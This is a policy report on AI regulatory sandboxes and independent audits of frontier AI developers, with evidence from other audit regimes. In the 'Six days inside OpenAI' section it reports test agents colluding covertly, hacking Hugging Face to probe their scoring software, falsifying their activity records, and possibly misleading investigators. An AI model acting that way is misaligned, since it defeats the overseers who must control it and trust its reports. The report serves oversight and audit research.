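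The sandbox's main product was a set of guides on the requirements for high-risk systems, which Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, published in December 2025. The guides were useful because the official standards were still missing. Anyone can use them, so the sandbox's largest effect, if it has one, is probably on firms that never took part. The Spanish government has since approved a bill that would allow more sandboxes, run by the authorities for particular sectors.

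Participants in Spain's sandbox were preparing for duties on high-risk AI systems that did not yet bind anyone. A firm that found a gap in its risk management could fix it without admitting to a breach. This made it easier to be candid, so the sandbox is a poor guide to how firms will behave once disclosing such a gap could lead to an investigation.

The Bundesnetzagentur's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project* describes a smaller pilot in Germany, a seven-month simulation that the federal network regulator ran from May 2025 with the federal data protection commissioner and the state of Hesse. ZEVEDI, a research network in Hesse, helped write the report. Two medical device firms spent about five months in the sandbox. Both were at an early stage and had no test data they could legally use, so nobody tested either product. The participants instead examined how the AI Act overlaps with the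 EU's medical device and data protection laws, and each firm left with recommendations and a roadmap.

The German report describes what went wrong or nearly did. Firms expected more help than the authorities could offer, since officials may explain what the law requires but may not act as a firm's lawyers. Both sides worried about trade secrets. Timing was also difficult, because a firm that enters too early has nothing to test, and one that enters with a finished product can no longer change it cheaply. The report suggests admitting firms at different stages, with a different focus for each stage, and turning away any firm whose problem an ordinary lawyer could solve.

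The pilot involved two firms and no tests, which is too little evidence for their conclusion that sandboxes are effective if authorities choose suitable cases and run them well. It did show that the procedure can work as a way of giving advice, but it provided no evidence on whether a sandbox finds dangerous faults.

### Late sandboxes and a new one in Brussels

The AI Act originally required every member state to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026. A year before that date, only Spain had one, according to a count by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern that Marcelin cites. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had announced no plans. The Commission had not yet adopted the detailed rules, so national authorities had to hire and train staff for a procedure that might still change.

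The 2026 amendments moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. A country can also meet its obligation by joining another country's sandbox, provided its own firms get equivalent coverage. This should help small states that cannot afford a full team of specialists.

The new date still leaves little time before the high-risk rules start. If the hiring firm applies on the day its national sandbox opens in August 2027, it may wait until November for an answer, and the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems take effect on 2 December. A project as long as Germany's would then finish in April 2028, four months after those rules take effect. Makers of AI inside regulated products have more time because their rules start in August 2028. Authorities that run pilots before the deadline, as the Commission encourages them to, can help firms that would otherwise finish too late.

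The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, also lets the AI Office open its own sandbox for the AI systems it supervises directly. With some exceptions, these are products built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer or a firm in the same group, and AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. A developer's own chatbot could qualify, but a hiring tool that a separate firm builds on the same model would normally go to a national sandbox.

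This is the EU sandbox most likely to matter for the largest developers, but it is only partly suited to them. The law allows the Office to open it but does not require it to, and sets no date. Small and mid-sized firms have priority, although most companies that make both a leading model and the products built on it are very large. The sandbox is also for AI systems, while a developer's duty to assess the serious risks of the underlying model is separate and has its own supervision.

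### What researchers have measured

The best outcome study, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024), examines how much capital firms raised before and after they entered the sandbox that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened for financial technology firms in 2016. The authority admitted firms in successive groups, so the researchers could compare the change in funding for firms that had entered with the change over the same period for firms outside.

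After entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15% more capital than firms that had not entered, and their chance of raising any capital rose by about half. For example, if a firm raised £1 million before entering and £1.5 million after, while a similar firm outside went from £1 million to £1.3 million over the same period, the estimated effect of the sandbox would be the gap between £1.5 million and £1.3 million, or about 15%. The researchers also found that firms in the sandbox were more likely to survive and to obtain patents. They attribute the funding gains to investors having better information about the firms and to lower regulatory costs.

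Selection could explain the increase in funding, because the authority chose firms that it thought innovative, useful to consumers and ready to test, and investors like such firms anyway. Comparing early entrants with later ones helps, because both groups passed the same screening. But a firm may apply just when it is about to look for investors, and its funding would then have risen without the sandbox. The evidence is still stronger than any available on AI sandboxes, and the sandbox probably did increase funding.

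But none of this measures safety. A firm can raise more money because its product has become less likely to hurt customers, or because investors expect less trouble from a friendly regulator. The study cannot show which explanation is right, and it did not count complaints, losses or injuries among customers. Spain's published results are applications, completed projects and guides. Of the four outcomes introduced at the start, these are evidence of paperwork and, for the 11 systems that their developers adapted, probably of changed practice. They do not show whether a sandbox has prevented an unsafe release.

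A safety study would follow the admitted systems after launch and compare them with those of applicants that just missed out. Spain's 12 systems would be too few for this. Suppose 5% of such systems have a serious incident in their first year. Even if the sandbox had no effect, there would be a 54% chance of no incidents among the 12, so a clean record would prove very little. If all 27 countries admitted 12 systems each, about 16 of the 324 would have an incident if sandboxes had no effect. Eight incidents instead would be some evidence of a benefit, if the comparison group was good. Where an authority has more suitable applicants than places, it could draw lots among them, which would remove most of the selection problem.

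National authorities must already publish annual reports on their sandboxes, or extracts from them, covering results, lessons and incidents. Under the November 2026 regulation, the Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings the member states together, are expected to evaluate the sandboxes, possibly through an independent body. Authorities could also record measures that are available sooner, such as how many serious faults a test revealed and how many of them the firm had fixed by the time it left the sandbox.

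### Shopping, capture and diplomas

Marcelin warns that some national authorities will have more money and staff than others, and that firms may choose the less stringent ones. Mutual recognition adds to this incentive, because participation has the same legal effect throughout the EU. A firm could take its hiring software to the most lenient authority and use the exit report everywhere. The Commission's response is a common set of criteria and templates, which will standardise the paperwork but can't make an overworked official examine a system more closely. A better reply is that an exit report gives the firm only a limited benefit. It speeds up a later assessment without replacing it, so an authority in another country can still find a fault that the first one missed.

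Regulatory capture is a danger that develops more slowly. An official who has spent five months helping a firm with its product may come to see the product as the firm does, and the same authority may later have to investigate it. Article 57 also requires authorities to use their discretion to support innovation. None of the five objectives it lists for sandboxes is to make products safer, although the authorities' duty to identify risks comes close. Involving data protection and other authorities should help, since it is harder for a firm to win over several regulators than one. But outsiders will find it difficult to check for capture, because the exit report becomes public only if both the firm and the authority agree, and even the Commission needs the firm's consent to read it.

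Some people worry that customers will take participation as an endorsement. The law is clear that it isn't one, but Spain's closing event included diplomas for the 11 systems, which firms could use in their marketing. The British funding results suggest that even investors, who have strong reasons to check what admission means, treat it as a good sign about a firm. An employer buying hiring software is likely to be less careful. Authorities could reduce the problem by requiring firms that advertise their participation to say what the sandbox tested and what it didn't.

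Spain's sandbox took only 12 systems from a national market, and Germany's pilot took only two firms. The German report accepts that authorities will have to turn firms away, but leaves open how to stop admitted firms from gaining an unfair lead through free expert advice and early knowledge of the regulator's thinking. The usual reply, which the report also makes, is to choose cases whose answers help everyone and publish those answers. This is convincing when the difficulty is a shared question of law, like the one about the hiring firm's recruiter and the top 20 candidates. It is less convincing when the difficulty lies in one firm's data or code, since the lessons may not transfer and the firm will want to keep them secret.

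Sandboxes also take up staff time. Marcelin cites a World Bank report warning that extra administration and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits of financial sandboxes. An engineer who spends half a year guiding one start-up is not inspecting other firms, and AI regulators have few engineers. An authority with only three should probably think carefully before assigning one to a firm that would have complied anyway.

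### Who applies and who stays away

Sandboxes are voluntary, and this affects what they can do more than any detail of their rules. For example, two firms might have the same product. The first wants to comply but doesn't know how. A sandbox offers it free advice, protection from fines and a faster assessment in return for some staff time. The second has found that its product fails a required test but plans to sell it anyway, for a gain of $50 million. It may think the regulator has a 5% chance of finding out if it stays out of the sandbox. If it enters, it has to show its tests to the regulator, which could stop the launch. No discount on fines would make up for that risk, so the second firm does not apply.

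The company that skipped its biological weapons test would not have applied to a sandbox either. It knew exactly what it had promised, and it was unwilling to wait five weeks, so it would not have entered a process that begins with a three-month wait for an answer.

This selection also affects what regulators learn, because they see records only from firms willing to share them and hear only about the problems those firms are willing to discuss. An authority that judged the whole market by its sandbox would conclude that most developers are honest but confused about the rules. It would then set its inspection rate too low for developers that understand the rules and deliberately break them.

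The sandbox can still indirectly affect firms that don't join. Once an authority has published a guide on what human oversight of a hiring tool requires, a firm that ignores it will find it harder to claim later that the rule was unclear. Officials who have worked through a dozen risk assessments know what a proper one contains and are more likely to notice when another firm's is incomplete. Both make a breach easier to prove, but the authority still needs a way to inspect firms that did not volunteer.

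## How independent audits of AI developers work

Developers can choose to stay out of a regulatory sandbox, but from January 2028 Illinois's SB 315 will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent organisation each year to examine its compliance. Two other states came close to requiring the same. California's SB 1047 would have mandated yearly audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and its successor, SB 53, left them out, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

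Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes the change as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. But processes can work as intended and still allow the release of a dangerous model.

### Keeping a promise and being safe

An Illinois auditor will check whether a developer did what it promised in its own framework, whereas a safety test examines whether the model is dangerous. Suppose a developer promises to give each new model 100 hacking tasks before release, and to add safeguards if the model completes at least half. It gives its latest model one attempt at each task. The model has a 15% chance of success per attempt, so it completes about 15 tasks, and the developer releases it without the added safeguards. An auditor who checks the test logs, the score and the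 release date will find nothing wrong.

But a criminal can try more than once. With ten independent attempts at each task, the model's chance of completing it rises to 80%, so an outside tester who allowed ten attempts would find that the model completes about 80 of the 100 tasks. The developer passes its audit even though its model is far over the developer's own danger threshold.

A developer can also break its framework without endangering anyone, for example by skipping a promised test on a harmless model. This gives developers a reason to promise little. NYU Stern's researchers point to published frameworks with phrases such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor can check. SB 315 requires a framework to address ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the security of unreleased models. An auditor can therefore report a missing subject,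 but the developer decides how demanding each commitment is.

The audit may still address safety indirectly, because the section of the law that the auditor checks also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the developer in the example had run the ten-attempt test, seen the result and then announced that its model posed little hacking risk, an auditor would have good reason to report the statement, but a developer that had never run the test could make the same statement in good faith.

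### One audit from start to finish

Suppose the company that skipped its biological weapons test made the release in March 2028 and hired its first auditor under SB 315 that autumn.

The company chooses and pays the auditor. Under the Senate-passed version of the bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. A company that newly qualifies as a large developer has 90 days before the duty begins (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

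The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but frontier AI does not yet have a detailed, generally accepted set, so the auditor has to build a checklist from the statute and the company's framework. For example, if the company promises an outside test before each major release, the auditor looks for a contract with the outside team, the team's finished report, and proof that the report came before the release.

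To do this, the auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of documents that the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid copying and note-taking. The Senate's text mentions materials but not staff interviews or a right to run the model, so a careful auditor would write both into the contract.

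Next, the auditor compares the documents with what happened. If the company made 20 releases during the year and the auditor examines five at random, the March release has only a 25% chance of being included. Examining every major release and sampling the minor ones would be better. For the March release, the auditor finds a contract with the outside team, a half-finished report, and minutes approving the launch five weeks before the team was due to finish.

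*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how such audits should work, recommends that the company then get a chance to correct factual errors and have its objections recorded. Under SB 315, the final report has to describe whether the company "substantially complied", list any material deviations with their rationale, and recommend improvements to its compliance process. The report also has to assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The lead auditor signs it. The words "substantially" and "material" leave room for judgement, so an auditor could find substantial compliance overall while listing the skipped test as a deviation.

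The audit clause sets no deadline for fixing a deviation, and the auditor does not have to return before the next yearly audit. Publicity pressures the company to correct the deviation, as does the Attorney General's power to sue over the documented breach. If the company receives the report in December and publishes it in January 2029, the public learns of the missing test ten months after the release. Brundage and colleagues would shorten the delay by adding a review after each major release or serious incident, and by letting an audit's conclusions lapse when the model or its safeguards change materially.

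The audit covers the section of the Act on frameworks and transparency, but the duty to report serious incidents to the state is in another section. An auditor would examine the company's procedures for handling incidents, because the framework must describe them, but would not necessarily check whether the company had reported every incident it was required to.

### What the state gets to read

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The company makes the redactions itself, on the same grounds allowed for its transparency reports, such as trade secrets and national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

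To redact the passage on the biological weapons test fairly, the company would black out the technical details and leave the sentence saying that the outside team never finished. An evasive company could remove the whole finding and describe it only as "information about biological risk".

State officials may not be able to tell the difference. DLA Piper's lawyers note that the signed law doesn't explicitly give any state body a right to the unredacted report. The Senate's version lets the two authorities request access to the report, but with the same redactions. It also exempts any unredacted reports the state holds from public records requests, so its drafters evidently expected the state to receive some. The Attorney General could presumably demand an unredacted report in a lawsuit, and the company must keep a copy while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. But the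 Attorney General would first need a reason to suspect that the redactions hid something.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much to rely on an auditor's statement that it found no serious problem. An auditor might make that statement after reading documents for three weeks or after monitoring a company for three years. They also give cost estimates, which are very uncertain.

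| Level | Length and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2: moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, decision records, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of favourable tests | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
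| AAL-3: high | Several years; full access to models, training data and internal messages on safety | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, hardware tests | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

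The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor trusts the company. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's statements at face value. At AAL-4, the auditor works like an arms control inspector and assumes that the company is well funded and trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. Cost is a weak objection to the recommended levels, since a $1 million audit would cost a company just over SB 315's $500 million revenue threshold about 0.2% of its revenue.

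SB 315 does not specify a level. The access to unredacted documents and the review of internal controls resemble AAL-2, but an auditor could arguably satisfy the clause without running the model. The law requires the report to describe its methods and the information reviewed, which should let an informed reader estimate roughly which level the audit reached.

Higher levels need deeper access because an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the company. A developer has many models at once, and an internal tool with broad permissions may be more dangerous than the chatbot the auditor tested. The developer can also change what a model can do after the audit by connecting it to new tools or relaxing a filter. Strong protection around the public product does little good if a thief can copy the underlying model from a poorly guarded server.

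Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see versions of a model without its safeguards, as well as incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs. They also want auditors to trace how the company used its computing hardware. If the declared training runs account for only 70% of the company's computing time, for example, the auditor can ask about the other 30%. The company should not be able to watch the auditor's tests or train its models on them. If it refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors already do.

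### Six days inside OpenAI

In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the results and an unusually candid account of the terms. METR, a research nonprofit, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free credits to run its models.

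The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether they had hidden their actions or worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI also set the period in scope, the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a narrower period starting on 7 July, and nearly all the records the investigators reviewed came from that period.

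The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

Within those limits, the investigators established that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had found a way to communicate, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to understand the software scoring their test, and many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. The investigators also found that some agents had falsified parts of their own activity records, on a small scale.

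OpenAI selected the investigators' first set of about 285 agent transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that could have missed agents that did other things. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. The investigators then looked for the transcripts behind 100 randomly chosen agent messages and, from the results, estimated that their data covered a bit over 90% of the relevant activity on the message board. The check relied on OpenAI for the messages, but it was much better than accepting a company's assurance that its files are complete.

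Other limits were harder to overcome. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not question or retest the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. They had far too much text to read in six days, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and METR could not rule out that they had deliberately misled the investigators.

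OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond the scope and terms of the engagement. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version. The published version opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The investigators did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, a worry that any auditor who needs the company's permission to return will always have. They acknowledge that this worry affected their judgement in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

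The investigators could not say whether OpenAI had missed warnings. OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, well before the period under investigation. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Mission Local that the investigators had done a good job but had barely addressed OpenAI's organisational failures. His criticism accurately describes the agreement, though a short investigation that tried to judge the whole company might have learned less about the agents.

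In an Illinois audit, the auditor would instead examine whether the company's safeguards and response matched its framework, and might never read a transcript of what the model did.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all voluntarily gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information for a risk assessment that METR published in May 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the assessment documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. Because participation is voluntary, companies can stop whenever they choose.

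### Licences and embedded evaluators

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026 by US representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would require large developers nationwide to undergo audits by an independent verification organisation licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office says CAISI could revoke the licence of an organisation that lost its independence or used obsolete methods. *A view from DC*, a commentary from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the audits would take place twice a year.

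The draft requires more of auditors than Illinois does. They would check whether a developer followed its framework and also whether the framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. In the hacking example, a licensed organisation could object that one attempt per task was too few. The full results would also be harder to hide, because the organisations would report to CAISI, could refer violations to the Attorney General, and would send their reports to any state attorney general who asked for them.

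For three years, the draft would also override state laws aimed at the development of AI models, probably including SB 315's audit clause. Illinois seems to have anticipated a federal law. Under the Senate's version of SB 315, a developer could comply by following a federal standard that the state had designated, as long as that standard required equivalent audits.

As introduced, Virginia's SB 384 would have let organisations apply to the state's information technology agency for a licence, according to VPAP's *SB384* (2026). Legislators amended the bill to require a study instead, and both chambers then passed it by wide margins. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) required a legislative commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether such a licensing system was feasible and what it would cost, and to consider whether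 measurable indicators of risk exist. Without such indicators, a licence would show that an organisation was competent and independent, but the organisation would still lack a reliable way to decide whether a model was safe.

California's latest proposal, AB 1 (the ASSURE Act), would have the state rather than the developer choose the auditor. Introduced by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan on 7 December 2026, it would place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers and require a catastrophic risk assessment before a developer uses a frontier model internally or releases it. The state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain a serious incident or disclose information about one. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026) defines large developers as those spending more than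 $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. A laboratory that spends this much but has no products to sell would therefore fall under the bill's strictest rules, although SB 53's revenue threshold excludes it.

An evaluator working inside the company could have noticed the missing biological weapons test in the week of the launch, when officials still had time to act. That is a large advantage over an annual audit. But an evaluator who works with a company's engineers every day may come to share their view of what is safe, as a sandbox supervisor might, so the state would be wise to rotate its evaluators.

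### Finding auditors and keeping them independent

Few people can do this work. If SB 315 covers the same five to eight companies that Brookings counted under SB 53, Illinois would need only five to eight audits a year, and the federal draft would need 10 to 16. But each audit may need specialists in biology, computer security, AI testing and corporate governance. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor assemble teams from several organisations, and that an accreditation programme train academic researchers who already have some of the skills. They would let people without accreditation do limited technical work under supervision. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an earlier California bill that would have set up a state register of AI auditors with minimum standards.

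A small market also makes independence difficult. In other fields, a client typically counts as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. If a specialist firm audited all eight companies for equal fees and had no other clients, each company would provide 12.5% of the firm's fees, which is over the 10% limit. The firm would need other work, but consulting for the companies it audits would create a new conflict of interest.

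Brundage and colleagues propose public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a ban on lead auditors holding shares in the company they examine. Other team members could hold shares if they disclosed them, because a complete ban might exclude too many experts. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in the growth of this market. They nevertheless acknowledge the central problem, that an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that do not depend on the company under audit. Illinois will charge large developers a fee to administer the Act, and a similar fee could pay for auditors whom the state chooses.

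### Standards, secrets and lawsuits

Technology trade groups opposed SB 315, arguing that there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that the 2028 start gives everyone time to prepare, and that the requirement will encourage people to develop the missing expertise. The objection has limited force against the Illinois requirement, because an auditor can check whether an outside team finished its report without a theory of AI safety. It is much stronger against the federal draft, under which auditors would have to decide what level of catastrophic risk is acceptable.

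NYU Stern's researchers suggest that Illinois's emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves. California has chosen to work on standards first. Governor Newsom has signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent assessments of AI risk, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. An earlier plan for the bill called for a commission of industry experts, academics and officials to write voluntary standards.

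Brundage and colleagues also want a body to inspect the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. A similar body for AI could repeat a sample of audits with the same access the original auditors had, compare the conclusions, and withdraw accreditation from audit firms whose work was poor. The government would approve the body's standards, but the body could pay more than a government agency and so compete for staff.

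Companies have good reason to protect their secrets, since an auditor's laptop could expose a valuable model or instructions for a cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues recommend on-site reading, monitored devices and secure computing environments where neither side can see the other's confidential material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such an environment, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

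Secrecy towards the public needs a different solution. Under the paper's proposal, the full report would go to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, while outsiders would read a summary the auditor had confirmed as fair. An arbitrator could settle disputes over redactions. SB 315 leaves redaction to the developer, but an Illinois auditor could negotiate a contractual right to say publicly whether the redactions hid anything important, following the example of the statement at the front of the OpenAI investigation.

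Auditors may also fear lawsuits. A company could sue over an honest finding that lowered its share price, and a small auditing firm might refuse to examine the riskiest models because of that risk. Researchers working outside a formal audit can lose their accounts if their safety testing breaks a developer's terms of service. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a legal protection for people who test in good faith under published rules, disclose problems responsibly and do not misuse what they find. It would cover both lawsuits and account closures, but testers would have to show that they had met the conditions if their conduct were disputed. Developers could offer much of this protection by contract, without a new law.

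The paper warns against protection so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable when an audited model causes harm. The federal draft comes closer to giving that protection. According to its sponsors' summary, verification organisations would be immune from claims over losses caused by a model they have audited, with no condition that they did the audit well. A careless organisation could still lose its licence, but that would not compensate the people harmed.

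## Whether required audits change behaviour

No law has yet made a frontier developer undergo a yearly safety audit of its models, so the evidence on whether such audits work comes from other fields. New York City requires audits of hiring software, the Indian state of Gujarat requires them of polluting factories, and the EU requires them of large online platforms.

### Hiring software in New York

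Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit every year, post the results online and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool favours people of each sex and race. If it advances 30% of men and 21% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with it.

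For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from employers that recruit Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

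The study does not show that 95% of these employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and the law offers no formal way to challenge that decision. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

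An employer without a posted audit may also not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have posted the report somewhere the students didn't look. Or it may have paid for an audit, disliked the result and kept it private, which is a breach. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". It leaves outsiders able to count only the employers that comply.

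Some employers probably hid bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

The incentives also discourage compliance. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A bad ratio on a public website could help someone win a much larger discrimination case, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client that breaking the audit law was the cheaper risk.

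New York City was unlikely to notice violations of its AI hiring law. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Hoodline (2026) reported that the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, relied on complaints to find violations and received only two about these tools. Applicants seldom know that software has screened them out, so they are unlikely to complain. In a sample of 32 companies, the agency had found one potential breach, while the Comptroller's staff found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

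If all 17 were real breaches, the agency had about a 6% chance of spotting a breach when it checked an employer. Even if every employer it caught paid the full $547,500, the expected penalty would be roughly $32,000 a year, and only for employers the agency chose to check.

The agency has since committed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Employers' lawyers now seem to expect more enforcement. Repeating the 2023 search would show whether employers have acted on WilmerHale's advice.

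The law changed some conduct before any of this. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had avoided the tools despite the lack of enforcement, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. It is unclear whether applicants gained, because nobody has to audit the human recruiters who took over.

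### Factories in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced a scheme that requires highly polluting plants to hire a certified auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. The rules included safeguards that would seem reasonable in an AI law. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

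The safeguards failed. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper audit cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator distrusted the reports and mostly reviewed them as a formality.

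The researchers and the regulator tested a different system in a two-year trial. They took 473 plants and divided them at random into two groups of nearly equal size. One group kept hiring its own auditors. For the other, the researchers changed the auditor's incentives in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and a small profit.
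- Engineers from independent colleges retook a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, engineers also retook readings at some of the plants that hired their own auditors. There, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often only just within it. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance were 80% less common, which implies a rate of about 6%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both groups at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the difference was not simply due to the trial recruiting more honest firms.

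About six months after the last audit visit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the median to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, which fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. Its files show that it took 4,269 actions against the sampled plants over about four years, from warning letters to orders cutting off the electricity.

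Every reformed plant got the whole package, so the trial cannot show which part produced the results. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor the plant can't dismiss may still take a bribe if nobody rechecks the readings. Rechecks are weak if a reputation for leniency still wins clients, and random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to cover the measurements. They also have some evidence, from outside the randomised comparison, that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself.

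The reform did not get more plants to file audits. Roughly 30% submitted none in a given year, with no statistically significant difference between the groups. The trial also took place in one Indian state, mainly at textile plants, where the law sets a numerical limit for each pollutant and a second engineer can repeat the measurement. It is still much stronger evidence than anything from New York or Brussels, because it has a proper comparison group and measures the effect on pollution, which is close to the harm the rules exist to prevent.

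### Large platforms in the EU

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main online safety law, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year to examine their compliance. They must publish both the audit report and their response to its recommendations.

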